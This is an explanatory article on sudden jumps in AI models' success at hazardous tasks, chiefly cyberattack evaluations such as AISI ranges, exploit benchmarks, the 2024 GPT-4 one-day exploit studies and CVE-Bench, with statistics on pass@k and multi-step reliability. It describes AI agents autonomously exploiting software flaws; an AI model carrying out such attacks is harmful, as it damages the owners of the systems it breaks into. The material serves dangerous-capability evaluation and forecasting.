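# Abrupt jumps in AI performance on hazardous tasks between model generations, 2023–2026

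## What counts as an abrupt jump on a hazardous task

In December 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had failed every time it attacked one simulated company network. Its successor, GPT-6 Astra, solved the same network in every run it completed, according to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range* (2026).

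Abrupt jumps have recurred since 2023, mostly in computer security but also in virology. They matter because developers and governments partly rely on tests of hazardous tasks to decide how to release a model and with what safeguards. If one model's near-zero score is a poor guide to how the next will perform, they have less warning than they appear to have.

### Terms

A task is hazardous if having an AI model do it would bring someone who wants to cause serious harm much closer to doing so. Most of the examples here come from computer security, and most of those involve exploits. An exploit is working code or input that uses a software flaw to make a system do something it should forbid. Some exploits use a known vulnerability (also called a one-day), a flaw that is public but that not every owner has patched. A zero-day exploit uses a flaw that the people who could fix it don't yet know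 about. OpenAI sets its most serious threshold in its Preparedness Framework, the company's rules for handling dangerous capabilities. A model crosses it if it can build working zero-day exploits for many hardened real-world critical systems without human help, or if it can devise and carry out a novel attack on hardened targets given only a high-level goal.

The second of those conditions describes an end-to-end task, which counts as done only when the final goal is reached. The skills or steps it requires are its components. For example, a baker who weighs, kneads, shapes and bakes well but always kills the yeast with water that is too hot has four of the five skills needed to make bread, yet every loaf fails. Once the baker learns to use cooler water, the loaves turn out well, even though the other four skills haven't changed.

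A model generation is a released model or a named checkpoint (a saved state of a model from some point in its training). The comparison is with either its predecessor from the same developer or the best earlier model from any developer. A jump is a rise from near-total failure to frequent success on the same task between adjacent generations. The definition has no numerical cut-off, and frequent success is a lower standard than reliable success.

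### Kinds of test

The easiest test to run is a question set. Evaluators put hundreds of questions to a model and score the answers automatically, which AISI describes as a common way to assess capabilities quickly. A right answer is good evidence that the model has the knowledge, but weaker evidence that it could use that knowledge over several hours of work in which things go wrong.

In a capture-the-flag task, the model must recover a hidden string, the flag, from a deliberately vulnerable system. AISI grades its own tasks in four levels, from "technical non-expert" to "expert". It acknowledges in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* that even the expert tasks test specific skills in isolation.

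Exploit benchmarks test models on real software flaws, but their scoring rules differ, which affects how abrupt a jump looks. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, describes several in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026). ExploitBench uses 41 flaws in V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser, and gives partial credit on a scale of 16 capabilities, the highest being the ability to run any code the attacker chooses. ExploitGym uses 898 flaws and gives a point only for that highest capability. A model that always reached the twelfth capability and no further would score 75% with partial credit and zero under the all-or-nothing rule.

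A cyber range is a simulated network on which a model can attempt a complete attack. AISI's range The Last Ones has 32 steps, which *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) groups into nine milestones. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete them all. Evaluators can report the average number of steps completed per run or the number of runs that complete every step, but only the second is an end-to-end score. Ranges are easier to attack than real networks in some respects. The Last Ones, for example, has no active defenders and doesn't penalize the model for setting off alarms.

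How large a jump looks depends heavily on which of these tests is used. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by Irregular, a company that evaluates models' offensive security skills, compared the same two OpenAI models on individual tasks it calls Atomic Challenges. Average scores rose from 94% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 100% for GPT-6 Astra in network attack simulation, from 85% to 100% in vulnerability research and exploitation, and from 51% to 52% in evasion. The challenges are not components of AISI's network, so these scores are not a breakdown of the AISI results. Still, the two models scored close together in most of these categories, although AISI's network separated them completely.

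### One attempt or several

The plainest score is the success rate per attempt, written p. An attacker may well be able to try more than once, though, and evaluators therefore also report pass@k, the probability of at least one success in k attempts. A single attempt fails with probability 1 − p. If the attempts are independent, all k fail with probability (1 − p)^k, so

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k.

A model that succeeds 30% of the time has a pass@10, the chance of at least one success in ten independent attempts, of 1 − 0.7^10, or about 97%. The bar is set at frequent success because, when users can retry freely, such a model is nearly as dangerous as one that always succeeds.

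Retrying can be risky, because a real defender may notice the first failure and block further attempts. Somebody also has to recognise a success. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021), the paper that introduced OpenAI's programming model Codex, describes pass@k as letting an all-knowing judge pick the best of k samples. A hacker has something close to that judge, because an exploit either works or it doesn't, but a person with ten conflicting pieces of laboratory advice does not. The attempts must also be separate draws from the model, a condition that *Beyond Pass@k* (2026) stresses. Ten tries based on the same mistaken idea are little better than one.

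The formula also applies only to a single task, not to the average score on a test. Codex solved 28.8% of 164 programming problems with one sample each. With 0.288 as the success rate and k = 100, the formula predicts that Codex would solve practically every problem, but it solved 70.2%. The prediction was too high because success rates vary widely between problems. Chen and colleagues print three sample problems on which a single attempt succeeded with probability 0.9, 0.17 and 0.005. Even a hundred attempts at the last of these would produce at least one success only about 39% of the time.

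There is a smaller trap in estimating pass@k from a handful of runs. Suppose a model succeeds in 2 runs out of 10 and one wants pass@5. Putting the measured 0.2 into the formula gives 67%, and Chen and colleagues show that this shortcut is biased. Their unbiased estimator takes n runs with c successes and works out what share of all possible groups of k runs would contain at least one success:

1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k),

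where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. Here it gives 1 − 56/252, or 78%.

Evaluators use different numbers of attempts (k), which can hide a jump or make one appear. AISI reports average success per attempt on its capture-the-flag tasks, while OpenAI, as Epoch AI notes, reports pass@12 on its own capture-the-flag tasks and pass@16 on its ranges. If one model succeeds in 20% of attempts at a task and the next succeeds in 90%, their scores at k = 12 are 93% and almost 100%, so the rise nearly disappears. If success per attempt instead goes from 0.5% to 10%, the scores at k = 12 are 6% and 72%, which looks like a clear jump even though the newer model still fails in 90% of attempts. Both are honest ways to report results, but scores with different k should not be compared with each other.

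Small numbers of attempts also make jumps harder to identify. AISI typically gives a model five runs at each capture-the-flag task and ten at a range. A model with a true success rate of 26% would still fail all ten runs about one time in twenty, so ten failures do not establish that p is zero. Likewise, ten successes in a row are compatible with a true rate of 74%. A move from none in ten to ten in ten is therefore far too large to be luck, but a move from none in ten to three in ten might partly be luck.

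### Two ways to size a jump

The obvious measure of a jump is the change in success rate on the same test. If the older model succeeded in 2% of attempts and the newer one in 80%, the change is 78 percentage points.

The alternative is to measure how many months ahead of the earlier trend a model is. This means fitting a line to past models' scores by release date and finding when the line would reach the new model's score. If scores had been rising by two points a month and a new model scores fourteen points above the line, it is seven months early. In April 2026, Epoch AI estimated that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was seven months ahead of the trend on an index combining about fifteen security benchmarks, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months.

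The size of a jump depends heavily on the trend line used to measure it. Some trends track a model's time horizon, which is the length of task it can complete at a stated success rate, measured by how long the task would take a skilled human. In November 2025 AISI estimated that the horizon for security tasks was doubling every 8 months. By February 2026 its estimate was 4.7 months, as Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports. AISI measured the faster pace from late 2024, when reasoning models appeared. These models are trained by reinforcement learning (rewarded trial and error) to work through a problem at length before answering. A model whose horizon is four times what the trend predicts for its release date is two doublings ahead, which is 16 months at the slower pace and a little over 9 at the faster one.

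The change in success rate and the lead over trend can also contradict each other. Suppose ability rises steadily, and six months of progress takes a model from 5% to 95% success on some task. Two models released six months apart, both exactly on trend, could then show a change of 90 points and a lead of zero months. The reverse happens when models score near a test's maximum, because a large gain in ability then barely changes the score. Epoch AI found this problem in several of the benchmarks first used to compare Mythos Preview with OpenAI's GPT-5.5. The maximum may also be well below 100%. ExploitGym's developers estimate that only 60 to 70% of its flaws permit the result that earns a point.

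The success rate seems a better guide to danger than the lead over trend, because it indicates what a person with access to the model can now do. The lead over trend indicates how surprising the result should have been.

### Which predecessor, and how long before

A jump is a comparison, and whoever picks the older model has a lot of influence over the answer. Irregular's CyScenarioBench, an end-to-end test scored by the share of fully completed runs, shows how much. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 reached 36.7% on it. Against Claude Opus 4.8, at 16.6%, that is more than double. Against Mythos Preview, at 29.2%, it is a modest gain. (Neither would count as a jump, because neither older model was near total failure.)

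Two models from the same developer probably share more of their design and training than models from different developers, so comparing them makes it easier to guess what changed. But if the developer was only catching up with its competitors, the comparison can make its progress look like a jump for the whole field. The December comparison may have this problem, because AISI had so far published results on that network only for OpenAI's models and expected to test other developers' models later.

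A single model name may refer to different versions. After its first tests of Mythos Preview, AISI received a newer checkpoint that scored higher and completed both of AISI's ranges for the first time. According to Epoch AI, some people who disagreed about how good Mythos Preview was were describing different versions of it.

Whether a jump counts as abrupt also depends on the time between the results being compared. No model could complete AISI's expert-level capture-the-flag tasks before April 2025, and Mythos Preview, announced in April 2026, succeeded on 73% of attempts. Several model generations came out during that year, so these two figures don't show whether the improvement was sudden or gradual.

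### What to ask of each case

To assess a reported jump, readers need to know which model failed, on which task, in how many attempts, and how close it came to the goal. They need the same details for the model that succeeded. A change from no complete runs to some means something different if the older model used to stop one step short than if it never got past the beginning.

Scores alone seldom show which component changed. Identifying it requires records of the attempts, which show where the older model got stuck, or separate tests of the individual skills.

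The last check is whether the two models were tested in the same way. A score depends partly on elicitation, meaning the prompts, tools, agent software and budget that evaluators use to draw out what a model can do. The easiest part to check is the token budget, the amount of text a model may read and write in one attempt. On The Last Ones, AISI stopped the older GPT-4o at 10 million tokens and let Mythos Preview run to 100 million. That gap may be harmless, as Epoch AI judged that GPT-4o had stopped improving well before its limit, but in general AISI finds that raising the cap changes both the measured capability and how fast the frontier appears to move. Sometimes evaluators also rebuild the test itself between generations. OpenAI ran its capture-the-flag tasks in one setup for o3 and earlier models and in a refactored one from GPT-5 onwards, and Epoch AI keeps the two sets of results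 separate.

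## How a many-step task can go from failure to success in one generation

AISI's range The Last Ones has 32 steps, and a model that gets stuck at any one of them doesn't finish. Two models that perform almost the same on short tasks can get different results on a long task like this. The newer model may have become slightly better at everything, or it may have learned the one thing the older model couldn't do. Models may also have been improving steadily without the score showing it.

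### Small gains that compound

Suppose a task has n steps, a model succeeds at each with probability p, and one failure ends the attempt. If the steps are independent, meaning that success at one doesn't change the odds at the next, the model completes the task with probability p^n. For 32 steps, that is about 3% when p is 0.90, 38% when p is 0.97 and 72% when p is 0.99. Somebody who tested the steps one at a time would see only a small gain in reliability.

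Raising the success rate per step from 0.90 to 0.99 adds only nine percentage points, but it cuts the error rate to a tenth. Whether a 32-step task succeeds depends roughly on the expected number of errors, which falls from 3.2 to 0.32. A long task goes from mostly failing to mostly succeeding as that number drops below one.

The formula also works in reverse. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, use it to find the longest task a model can complete with a chosen success rate s:

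H = ln(s) / ln(p).

With s at 50%, a model can manage about 7 steps when p = 0.90, 23 when p = 0.97, 69 when p = 0.99, and 138 when p = 0.995. The last increase, of half a percentage point, doubles the length of task the model can manage, but on a test of single steps the model would appear to have stopped improving.

### One missing skill

Suppose a model succeeds at nine of a task's ten components with probability 0.95 each, and at the tenth with probability 0.01. It completes the whole task 0.95^9 × 0.01, or 0.6%, of the time. If only the tenth component improves, to 0.80, it completes the task 50% of the time.

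The average reliability of the components rises from 86% to 94%, which would not look alarming. Putting the older model's average into p^n would also give it a 21% chance of completing the task, more than thirty times the true figure. For a given average, the product is highest when all the components are equally reliable, so average scores overstate what a model with one serious weakness can do.

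A missing component also makes early warning hard. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) points out that a dangerous capability could appear at the same time as the simpler precursor skills that evaluators often hope to see first. In the example, nine precursors could have been in place for years without their scores indicating when the tenth would follow.

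### All-or-nothing scores

A scoring effect occurs when ability rises smoothly but a model gets no credit until it completes the whole task. The table applies the p^n formula to a 32-step task and also shows the average number of steps a model would complete before its first failure.

| Success per step | Runs that complete all 32 steps | Average steps completed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 0.001% | 2.3 |
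| 0.80 | 0.08% | 4.0 |
| 0.90 | 3% | 8.7 |
| 0.97 | 38% | 20.1 |
| 0.99 | 72% | 27.2 |

If five model generations, one for each row, made ten runs each, the first two would almost certainly record no complete runs, and the third would have a 71% chance of recording none. If the third did record none, anyone looking only at complete runs would see three generations of failure and then a sudden success, even though the average number of steps completed would have nearly quadrupled before that success.

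These numbers fit a reliability gain and a scoring effect equally well. The two explanations are compatible here, because one is about what changed in the model and the other is about why the change was hard to see. But a scoring effect can also produce an apparent jump without any compounding. If each generation completes one more stage of a task and the score counts only the final stage, the last generation appears to jump even though it made the same progress as the others.

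### What step-by-step records would show

Records of where each run stopped can help distinguish between the explanations. If the jump came from a gain in reliability, the older model's failures are spread over many steps. With p at 0.90, 10% of all runs stop at the first step, 9% at the second and about 8% at the third. These shares shrink only because fewer runs reach each later step. Evaluators can correct for this by dividing the failures at each step by the number of runs that reached it. The resulting failure rate would be about 10% at every step for the older model and lower at every step for the newer one.

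When a model lacks one component of a task, its failures cluster at that step. If the weak component in the earlier example comes seventh of ten, about 73 runs in 100 stop there and fewer than one gets past it. The newer model's failure rate should be much lower at that step and about the same at the others.

A partial-credit score that climbs steadily through the generations in which no model completed the task is a sign of a scoring effect. But partial credit doesn't always produce a smooth curve. If the weak component comes last, fixing it raises the average from 7.0 steps to 7.5, while complete runs go from 0.6% to 50%. If it comes first, fixing it raises the average from 0.1 steps to 6.4. In that case the average and the completion rate both jump, because a model that can't get past the first step never reaches the later steps it could do.

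Evaluators could also give the older model the result of the step they suspect and let it continue. If that step was the missing component, the success rate should rise from 0.6% to 63%. If the model is instead unreliable at every step, with p at 0.90 over 32 steps, skipping one step raises the rate only from 3.4% to 3.8%. This seems a better test than counting failures because it checks whether the older model could already do the rest of the task.

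The explanation for a jump also depends on what evaluators count as a step. A step that a model passes 1% of the time might consist of 40 smaller actions, each with a success rate of 89%. If the rate for those actions rises to 99.45%, the model passes the step 80% of the time. In the step-level records, the earlier model would seem to lack a component, though a closer look would show that the newer model had only become more reliable at each action. Both descriptions would be correct, but they suggest different things about what the developer improved.

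### The dispute over emergent abilities

Before most of the cases in hazardous domains, researchers had a similar argument about models of different sizes. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) called an ability emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones don't, so that it can't be predicted by extending the smaller models' scores. One example was three-digit addition and subtraction. The scores of OpenAI's GPT-3 models stayed close to zero while training computation grew by several orders of magnitude, then rose sharply at 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that training sets). On a test of word meaning called Word in Context, even the largest GPT-3 did no better than guessing, and its developers suspected that the model's design was the cause. Google's PaLM later beat guessing when it was made large enough, without the redesign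 they had suggested.

*Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) attributes many of these jumps to how answers are scored. It assumes that a model's chance of getting each token (a short chunk of text) right improves smoothly with size. If an answer counts only when all its tokens are right, accuracy is roughly that chance raised to the power of the answer's length in tokens, which is p^n again. For long answers, accuracy then appears to jump as model size increases.

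Schaeffer and his co-authors then tested the idea on two arithmetic tasks with models from the GPT-3 family. Performance rose suddenly when they scored the answers by exact match, but smoothly when they scored the same answers by the number of wrong tokens. When they added more test questions, they found that even the small models performed above chance, which a smaller test had been too coarse to detect. In BIG-Bench, a collection of over 200 tests, more than 92% of the abilities that others had labelled emergent appeared under two scores, exact match and multiple choice. They also deliberately produced emergent abilities in image-processing networks, where they knew of no earlier reports of such jumps, by choosing a harsh enough score.

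Wei and colleagues had already noted in their 2022 paper that exact-match scoring could make compounding gains look like emergence, but they thought this explanation was incomplete because jumps also occurred on classification tasks, where the model only picks an option. Schaeffer and colleagues argued that picking an option also involves a threshold, since a model gets no credit until it rates the right option above the others, however close it was before. When they replaced multiple-choice grades with a score based on the probabilities a model assigned, the jumps they examined in Google's LaMDA models disappeared.

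Wei, in *Common arguments regarding emergent abilities*, replied that the harsh score is often the one people care about. Someone who asks for 15 + 23 wants 38, and 37 is little use to them. He agreed that a smooth substitute would be valuable if it could predict when the harsh score would rise, but he had seen no substantial evidence that one could. He also showed that on one task, transliteration from the phonetic alphabet, even the smooth measure had a large kink. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) similarly says that "we ultimately care about the nonlinear metric, not its linear cousin". It adds that researchers may be choosing the smooth measure in hindsight, since they tend to look for one after seeing the jump.

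For hazardous tasks, Wei's reply is convincing when the model works alone, because an unfinished exploit gives no access and an attack on a network either succeeds or fails. It is less convincing when a skilled person works with the model, because that person may be able to finish the exploit, and partial credit then measures help the person actually received.

Later work has made it harder to attribute every jump to scoring. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) trained more than 30 models of up to 32 billion parameters. They compared the models by pre-training loss, which measures how badly a model predicts the next token of ordinary text. Models with the same loss performed similarly regardless of size. Scores improved steadily from the start on eight of twelve tests. On the other four, which consisted of exam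 questions and mathematical word problems in English and Chinese, scores were no better than guessing until the loss fell to about 2.2.

On the exam questions, Du and colleagues found the same threshold when they measured the probability a model gave to the right answer, which is a continuous score. Another continuous score improved before the threshold, although they argue that this need not mean the models were getting better at the task. Past the threshold, scores climbed gradually. The result supports the idea that improvement can start late, which is enough to make a forecast based on earlier models wrong, but it doesn't show models going suddenly from near-total failure to frequent success.

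*Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024) reports smooth measures of progress for some emergent abilities but finds too little evidence that such measures exist for all of them. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) still describes the suddenness of emergent abilities as contested.

### Whether steps fail independently

The arithmetic so far assumes that steps are independent, which is false for real tasks. Suppose a model reads a network's layout correctly in half its runs and misreads it in the rest, and its success rate per step is 0.99 in the good runs and 0.81 in the bad ones. At the average rate of 0.90, the formula gives a 3% chance of completing 32 steps. The actual chance is 36%, almost all of it from the good runs. Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge that independence is also false for tokens and use it as an approximation.

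The best-known data on long tasks come from METR, a research organisation that measures how long a task AI agents can complete. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, found that METR's results fit fairly well with a simple rule that an agent has the same chance of failing in every minute a human would need for the task. This is p^n with minutes in place of steps, known in survival analysis as a constant hazard. Under this rule, each agent has a half-life, so if it succeeds at half of all one-day tasks, it should succeed at a quarter of two-day tasks.

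If an agent's hazard rate is constant, its 80% time horizon should be about a third of its 50% horizon (ln(0.8)/ln(0.5) ≈ 0.32). METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) reports 80% horizons only a quarter to a sixth as long as the 50% ones, so agents fail more often on fairly short tasks than a constant hazard rate implies.

Even as a rough guide, the rule implies that steady gains in reliability can raise the success rate only so fast. For success on a fixed task to rise from 5% to 50%, the horizon must grow 4.3-fold, a little over two doublings. That takes about ten months at 4.7 months per doubling, the faster of AISI's two estimates. A successor released after six months would reach only 29%. Going from no successes to nearly all in one generation therefore requires either an unusually large gain in reliability or a cause other than compounding.

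Ord has since dropped the assumption of a constant hazard rate. Hamilton (2026) refitted METR's data with a curve that lets the failure rate change as a task goes on, and the fitted rate declined for every model. From this, Ord concluded in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* that agents that get through the early part of a task become more likely to finish it. Hamilton was more cautious, because his curve fitted about as well as METR's own and longer tasks in the data also tend to be harder.

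*Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) shows that curves of success rate against task length can't settle whether an agent becomes less likely to fail as it works through a task. For example, suppose an agent gets through each hour of work with probability 0.9 on half of all tasks and 0.1 on the other half. It succeeds at 50% of one-hour tasks and 41% of two-hour tasks, the average of 0.81 and 0.01. If every task had the same constant failure rate, it would succeed at only 25% of two-hour tasks. The failure rate seems to fall over time, even though it is constant within each task, because the agent fails most of the hard tasks in the first hour.

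Zhao's solution is to run the same task more than once. In the example, two separate runs at a one-hour task have a 41% chance of both succeeding, the same as the chance that one run at a two-hour task succeeds. If the failure rate rose during a task, the two-hour runs would do worse than the pairs. Zhao found no evidence in METR's data that the rate falls. There was some evidence that it rises for the five strongest models in the older of two data releases, but in the newer release this depended on whether METR had timed humans on the tasks or estimated the times. A rising rate could also mean only that difficulty for an AI grows faster than the time a human needs.

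Sinha's group studied the same question directly, using a task that was hard only because it was long. They gave models a list of words paired with numbers and had them keep a running total, one word per turn. Most models were almost perfect on the first turn, but even the best of them, Qwen3-32B, had made a mistake in more than half its runs within 15 turns. With a steady success rate of 0.99 per turn, reaching that point would have taken 69 turns. Accuracy per turn fell as the runs went on.

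To find out why, Sinha and colleagues replaced the models' earlier answers with ones containing a chosen share of errors. When the history had no errors, the largest models were still nearly perfect at turn 100. Models did worse as the share of errors rose, and making them larger didn't fix this. Reasoning versions of Qwen3 did not get worse, even when every earlier answer was wrong. The task is artificial, and the researchers say that doing well on it is necessary but not sufficient for long real-world tasks.

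A weakness that begins only after a model's first error can't lower its chance of a flawless run. It matters when the model could still repair the damage, and most real tasks allow some repair. If a model with a success rate of 0.90 per step notices each failure and gets one fresh try, its success rate per step rises to 1 − 0.1², or 0.99. Over 32 steps, the share of runs it finishes rises from 3% to 72%. The extra tries add about 10% to the work. Without them, the model would need 37 attempts at the whole task for the same chance of at least one success.

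Retrying a step or a whole task only helps if the model does something different, which older models were often bad at. METR's staff read failed runs by GPT-4 and a later model, and *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* reports that GPT-4 tended to repeat the action that had just failed, while the later model was much better at adapting to its mistakes.

Step-by-step records are harder to interpret when a model learns to recover from errors. The model has gained a single missing skill, but its performance would improve at every step at once, just as it would if the model had become more reliable. A larger token budget could have the same effect on an unchanged model by giving it room to try again.

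## 2023–2024: GPT-4 and the exploitation of known vulnerabilities

In early 2024, a team at the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign published two experiments in which OpenAI's GPT-4 often broke into software that its predecessor, GPT-3.5, could hardly ever exploit. Both models are long out of date, but the experiments are still useful because the team gave them the same tasks, and because later researchers ran similar tests on a larger set of flaws.

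### The two experiments

Fang, Bindu and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Agents can Autonomously Hack Websites*, built 15 websites with one security flaw each and asked models to break in without telling them what the flaw was. Each model worked as an agent, with software passing its commands to a web browser, a command line and a Python interpreter and returning the results. They also gave the agent six general documents on web hacking to consult, and they used a detailed prompt to encourage it to be creative and to change strategy when one failed. The agent had five attempts of up to ten minutes at each site.

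Two months later, *LLM Agents can Autonomously Exploit One-day Vulnerabilities* (Fang, Bindu and colleagues, 2024) extended the team's tests to real software, using 15 known vulnerabilities in web applications, Python packages and a tool for running isolated programs. Fourteen came from the CVE database, a public catalogue of disclosed software flaws. The other came from an academic paper, and thieves had used a form of it to steal $50 million from a cryptocurrency exchange. The agent was only 91 lines of code. It had similar tools plus web search, and it could read the public description of each flaw. The researchers judged by hand whether it had succeeded.

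| Model | Websites, five attempts | Websites, per attempt | Known flaws, five attempts | Known flaws, per attempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 73.3% | 42.7% | 86.7% | 40.0% |
| GPT-3.5 | 6.7% | 2.7% | 0% | 0% |
| Each of eight open models | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The open models, whose weights anyone can download, ranged from 7-billion-parameter versions of Mistral and LLaMA-2 to the 70-billion-parameter LLaMA-2 Chat.

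GPT-4's widely quoted 87% success rate means that it exploited 13 of the 15 known vulnerabilities at least once in five attempts. It succeeded in 30 of its 75 attempts (40%), while GPT-3.5 never succeeded. The difference is far too large to be due to chance, and it counts as a jump because GPT-4 succeeded frequently.

The jump may have been less sudden than the model names suggest. The researchers reported that their version of GPT-4 had a knowledge cutoff of November 2023, so it was newer than the original, released in March 2023. They did not test the original on the same vulnerabilities.

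Two open-source vulnerability scanners, ZAP and Metasploit, also scored 0%, but this is a weak comparison. The researchers couldn't run them on several of the flaws, such as those in Python packages, and said the scanners can't exploit flaws on their own.

### Without the description

Without the public descriptions, GPT-4 exploited one of the 15 flaws (7%), compared with 13 when it had them. A description tells the agent what the flaw is, so the agent doesn't have to find it. The difference therefore suggests that GPT-4 could do much of the remaining work and that finding the flaw was the step it was missing.

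That explanation is slightly too simple. Without a description, GPT-4 identified the correct flaw in five cases but exploited only one of them. If it had exploited the flaws it found as often as the ones described to it, it would have succeeded with about four. The descriptions must have supplied more than the identity of the flaw, perhaps its location or useful terms for a web search.

GPT-4 also searched too little. It took an average of 21.3 actions without the vulnerability description and 24.3 with it, even though the task was much larger without it. In one case Fang and colleagues examined, the agent typically chose one type of attack and tried variations of it without switching to another. They suspected that the numbers of actions were similar partly because the model could process only a limited length of text at once. They suggested, but did not test, adding a planning module and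 subagents that could each try a different attack.

Without being told the flaw, GPT-4 could find familiar ones in purpose-built sites, but it rarely found any in software that people actually used. In the website study, it broke into 11 of the 15 sites, which the researchers had built around standard types of attack. It succeeded every time on two of these types, which Fang and colleagues thought it had probably met many times in training. When they tested it on about 50 real websites, chosen partly because they looked old and poorly maintained, it found a flaw in one.

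### What GPT-4 had that GPT-3.5 lacked

GPT-3.5 failed even with the descriptions, so it must have lacked something other than the ability to find flaws. The missing ability may have been using tools reliably, following a long plan, handling enough context (the text a model can take into account at once) or recovering from errors. The researchers tested none of these separately. In the website study, they did test the hacking documents and the detailed prompt by removing them from the GPT-4 agent.

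With either of these aids removed, GPT-4 broke into none of the sites rated hard and few of those rated medium. With both removed, its score fell from 73% to 13%, which the researchers describe as comparable to GPT-3.5. The aids therefore improved the score about as much as the new model generation did. Neither paper reports searching for a prompt better suited to GPT-3.5, so some of that model's failures may reflect how the researchers tested it. The same problem affects many scores of older models.

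The evidence about tool use comes from reading the models' runs. Fang and colleagues write that GPT-3.5 and the open models "appear to be much worse at tool use", and many of the open models failed in the website study because they couldn't operate the tools. The open model OpenChat 3.5 did use the tools properly and tried the right kind of attack in 25% of its attempts, including every attempt at the simplest database attack, but it never broke in. Fang and colleagues found that it didn't use what it learned from probing a site to adjust the attack, while GPT-4 did.

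OpenChat 3.5's failure shows that working tools were not enough and makes recovery from errors the best-supported of the four candidates. Because OpenChat 3.5 is a different model, its failure is only indirect evidence about GPT-3.5.

A better ability to follow long plans may also explain GPT-4's advantage. Its runs on the known flaws averaged about 24 actions. If every action had to succeed, a model would need a 96% success rate per action to complete 40% of runs, and a model with an 80% success rate would complete only about one run in 200. In the website study, GPT-3.5 succeeded in only two of 75 attempts, both on an attack that took GPT-4 about six tool calls. But GPT-3.5 also failed all five attempts at an attack that took GPT-4 about five calls, so length may not be the whole explanation.

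The website paper also credits GPT-4's ability to use a long context. The researchers didn't test GPT-4 with a shorter context because they considered context management necessary for the agent to work at all. They called the result on known vulnerabilities a possible emergent capability and said it needed more investigation. Neither paper includes records of where GPT-3.5's runs stopped, which could have helped to distinguish a missing skill from general unreliability.

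### The objections

The most serious objection is that GPT-4 may have copied its exploits. Security researcher Chris Rohlf's *No, LLM Agents can not Autonomously Exploit One-day Vulnerabilities* (2024) identified public exploits for 11 of the flaws. Most were a few lines long, and the official vulnerability database linked to them. Rohlf argued that because the agent could search the web, it was probably combining existing material. He considered this useful automation, but not evidence that the agent could write exploits.

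Fang and colleagues report that 11 of the 15 flaws became public after GPT-4's training data ended, and that GPT-4 exploited nine of those (82%). This makes it unlikely that GPT-4 was mostly reproducing exploits from its training data, but it doesn't rule out that it found them online. They also point out that many disclosures don't include step-by-step instructions, though this is a claim about disclosures in general. Rohlf tried giving GPT-4 only the description of one flaw, and it failed because the description omitted a detail that the public exploits contained. One manual trial can't settle whether GPT-4 relied on exploits it found online. Rerunning the whole test without web search would have been much more informative.

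Even if Rohlf is right and GPT-4 only found published exploits and made them work, it was still clearly better than GPT-3.5, which exploited nothing in the same kind of agent. Finding and using a published exploit is a less dangerous ability than writing a new one, because an attacker could have used the published one anyway.

Nobody outside the team could check which of the two GPT-4 had done. Fang and colleagues did not publish their prompts because OpenAI had asked them not to, but they offered to share them on request. Rohlf objected that they had released no code or model outputs either, and he thought that publishing the material would have put nobody at risk. He had already disputed the earlier website experiment in *No, LLM Agents Cannot Autonomously "Hack" Websites*. The caution about the prompts is understandable, but even a count of how often the agent opened a page containing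 an exploit would have helped.

The test also included only 15 flaws, so even if they were a random sample, 13 successes would be compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 60% to 98%. The sample was not random, because the team left out closed-source software and any flaw it couldn't reproduce. Rohlf suspected that flaws that are easy to reproduce are also easy to exploit. When some of the same researchers later introduced a larger test, they acknowledged that the earlier work covered only a limited range of tasks and attacks.

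The comparison also left out GPT-4's strongest competitors, including Anthropic's and Google's models. The researchers reused the ten models from their website study, for which they had chosen the open models because they ranked high in a public chatbot ranking. The results are therefore evidence of a jump from OpenAI's previous generation, but don't show that GPT-4 was ahead of every other developer's models.

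### CVE-Bench

*CVE-Bench* (Zhu, Kellermann and colleagues, 2025), the larger test, contains 40 flaws in open-source web applications, all rated critical and published within about six weeks in 2024. An agent succeeds if it causes any of eight kinds of damage, such as taking the site offline or reading a secret database table, and a program checks the result. The agent receives the public description of the flaw in the one-day setting but not in the zero-day setting.

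Zhu and colleagues tested three agents, all running GPT-4o, a successor to GPT-4. Their paper gives conflicting figures for the best result. In the introduction, it is 13% in five attempts with a description of the vulnerability. In the results section and conclusion, it is 25% with the description and 13% without. Both figures with the description are far below the 87% of the year before.

Several things changed between the two tests, and nobody has separated their effects. The score on CVE-Bench was probably lower partly because it included only critical flaws from a fixed period, which left less room for easy cases to dominate. CVE-Bench also stopped agents after 30 rounds, which may have lowered the score further. In the earlier test, GPT-4's runs averaged more than 30 actions on three of the 13 flaws it exploited, and one successful run took 100.

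Results also depended on the agent software. Zhu's team tested an agent designed for capture-the-flag tasks, which had a success rate of only 2.5% when given the vulnerability description. The two other agents did better, one by using a team of specialised agents and a standard database-attack tool, the other by criticising and correcting its own work. The failures Zhu's team describes include exploring too few options, misusing tools and misunderstanding the task. On harder tasks, GPT-4o still showed the same kinds of weakness that could explain GPT-3.5's failures.

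Success in the zero-day setting, where agents get no description of the vulnerability, doesn't always mean finding the flaw that the task was built around. One agent did better without the description than with it, because it was free to find an easier flaw.

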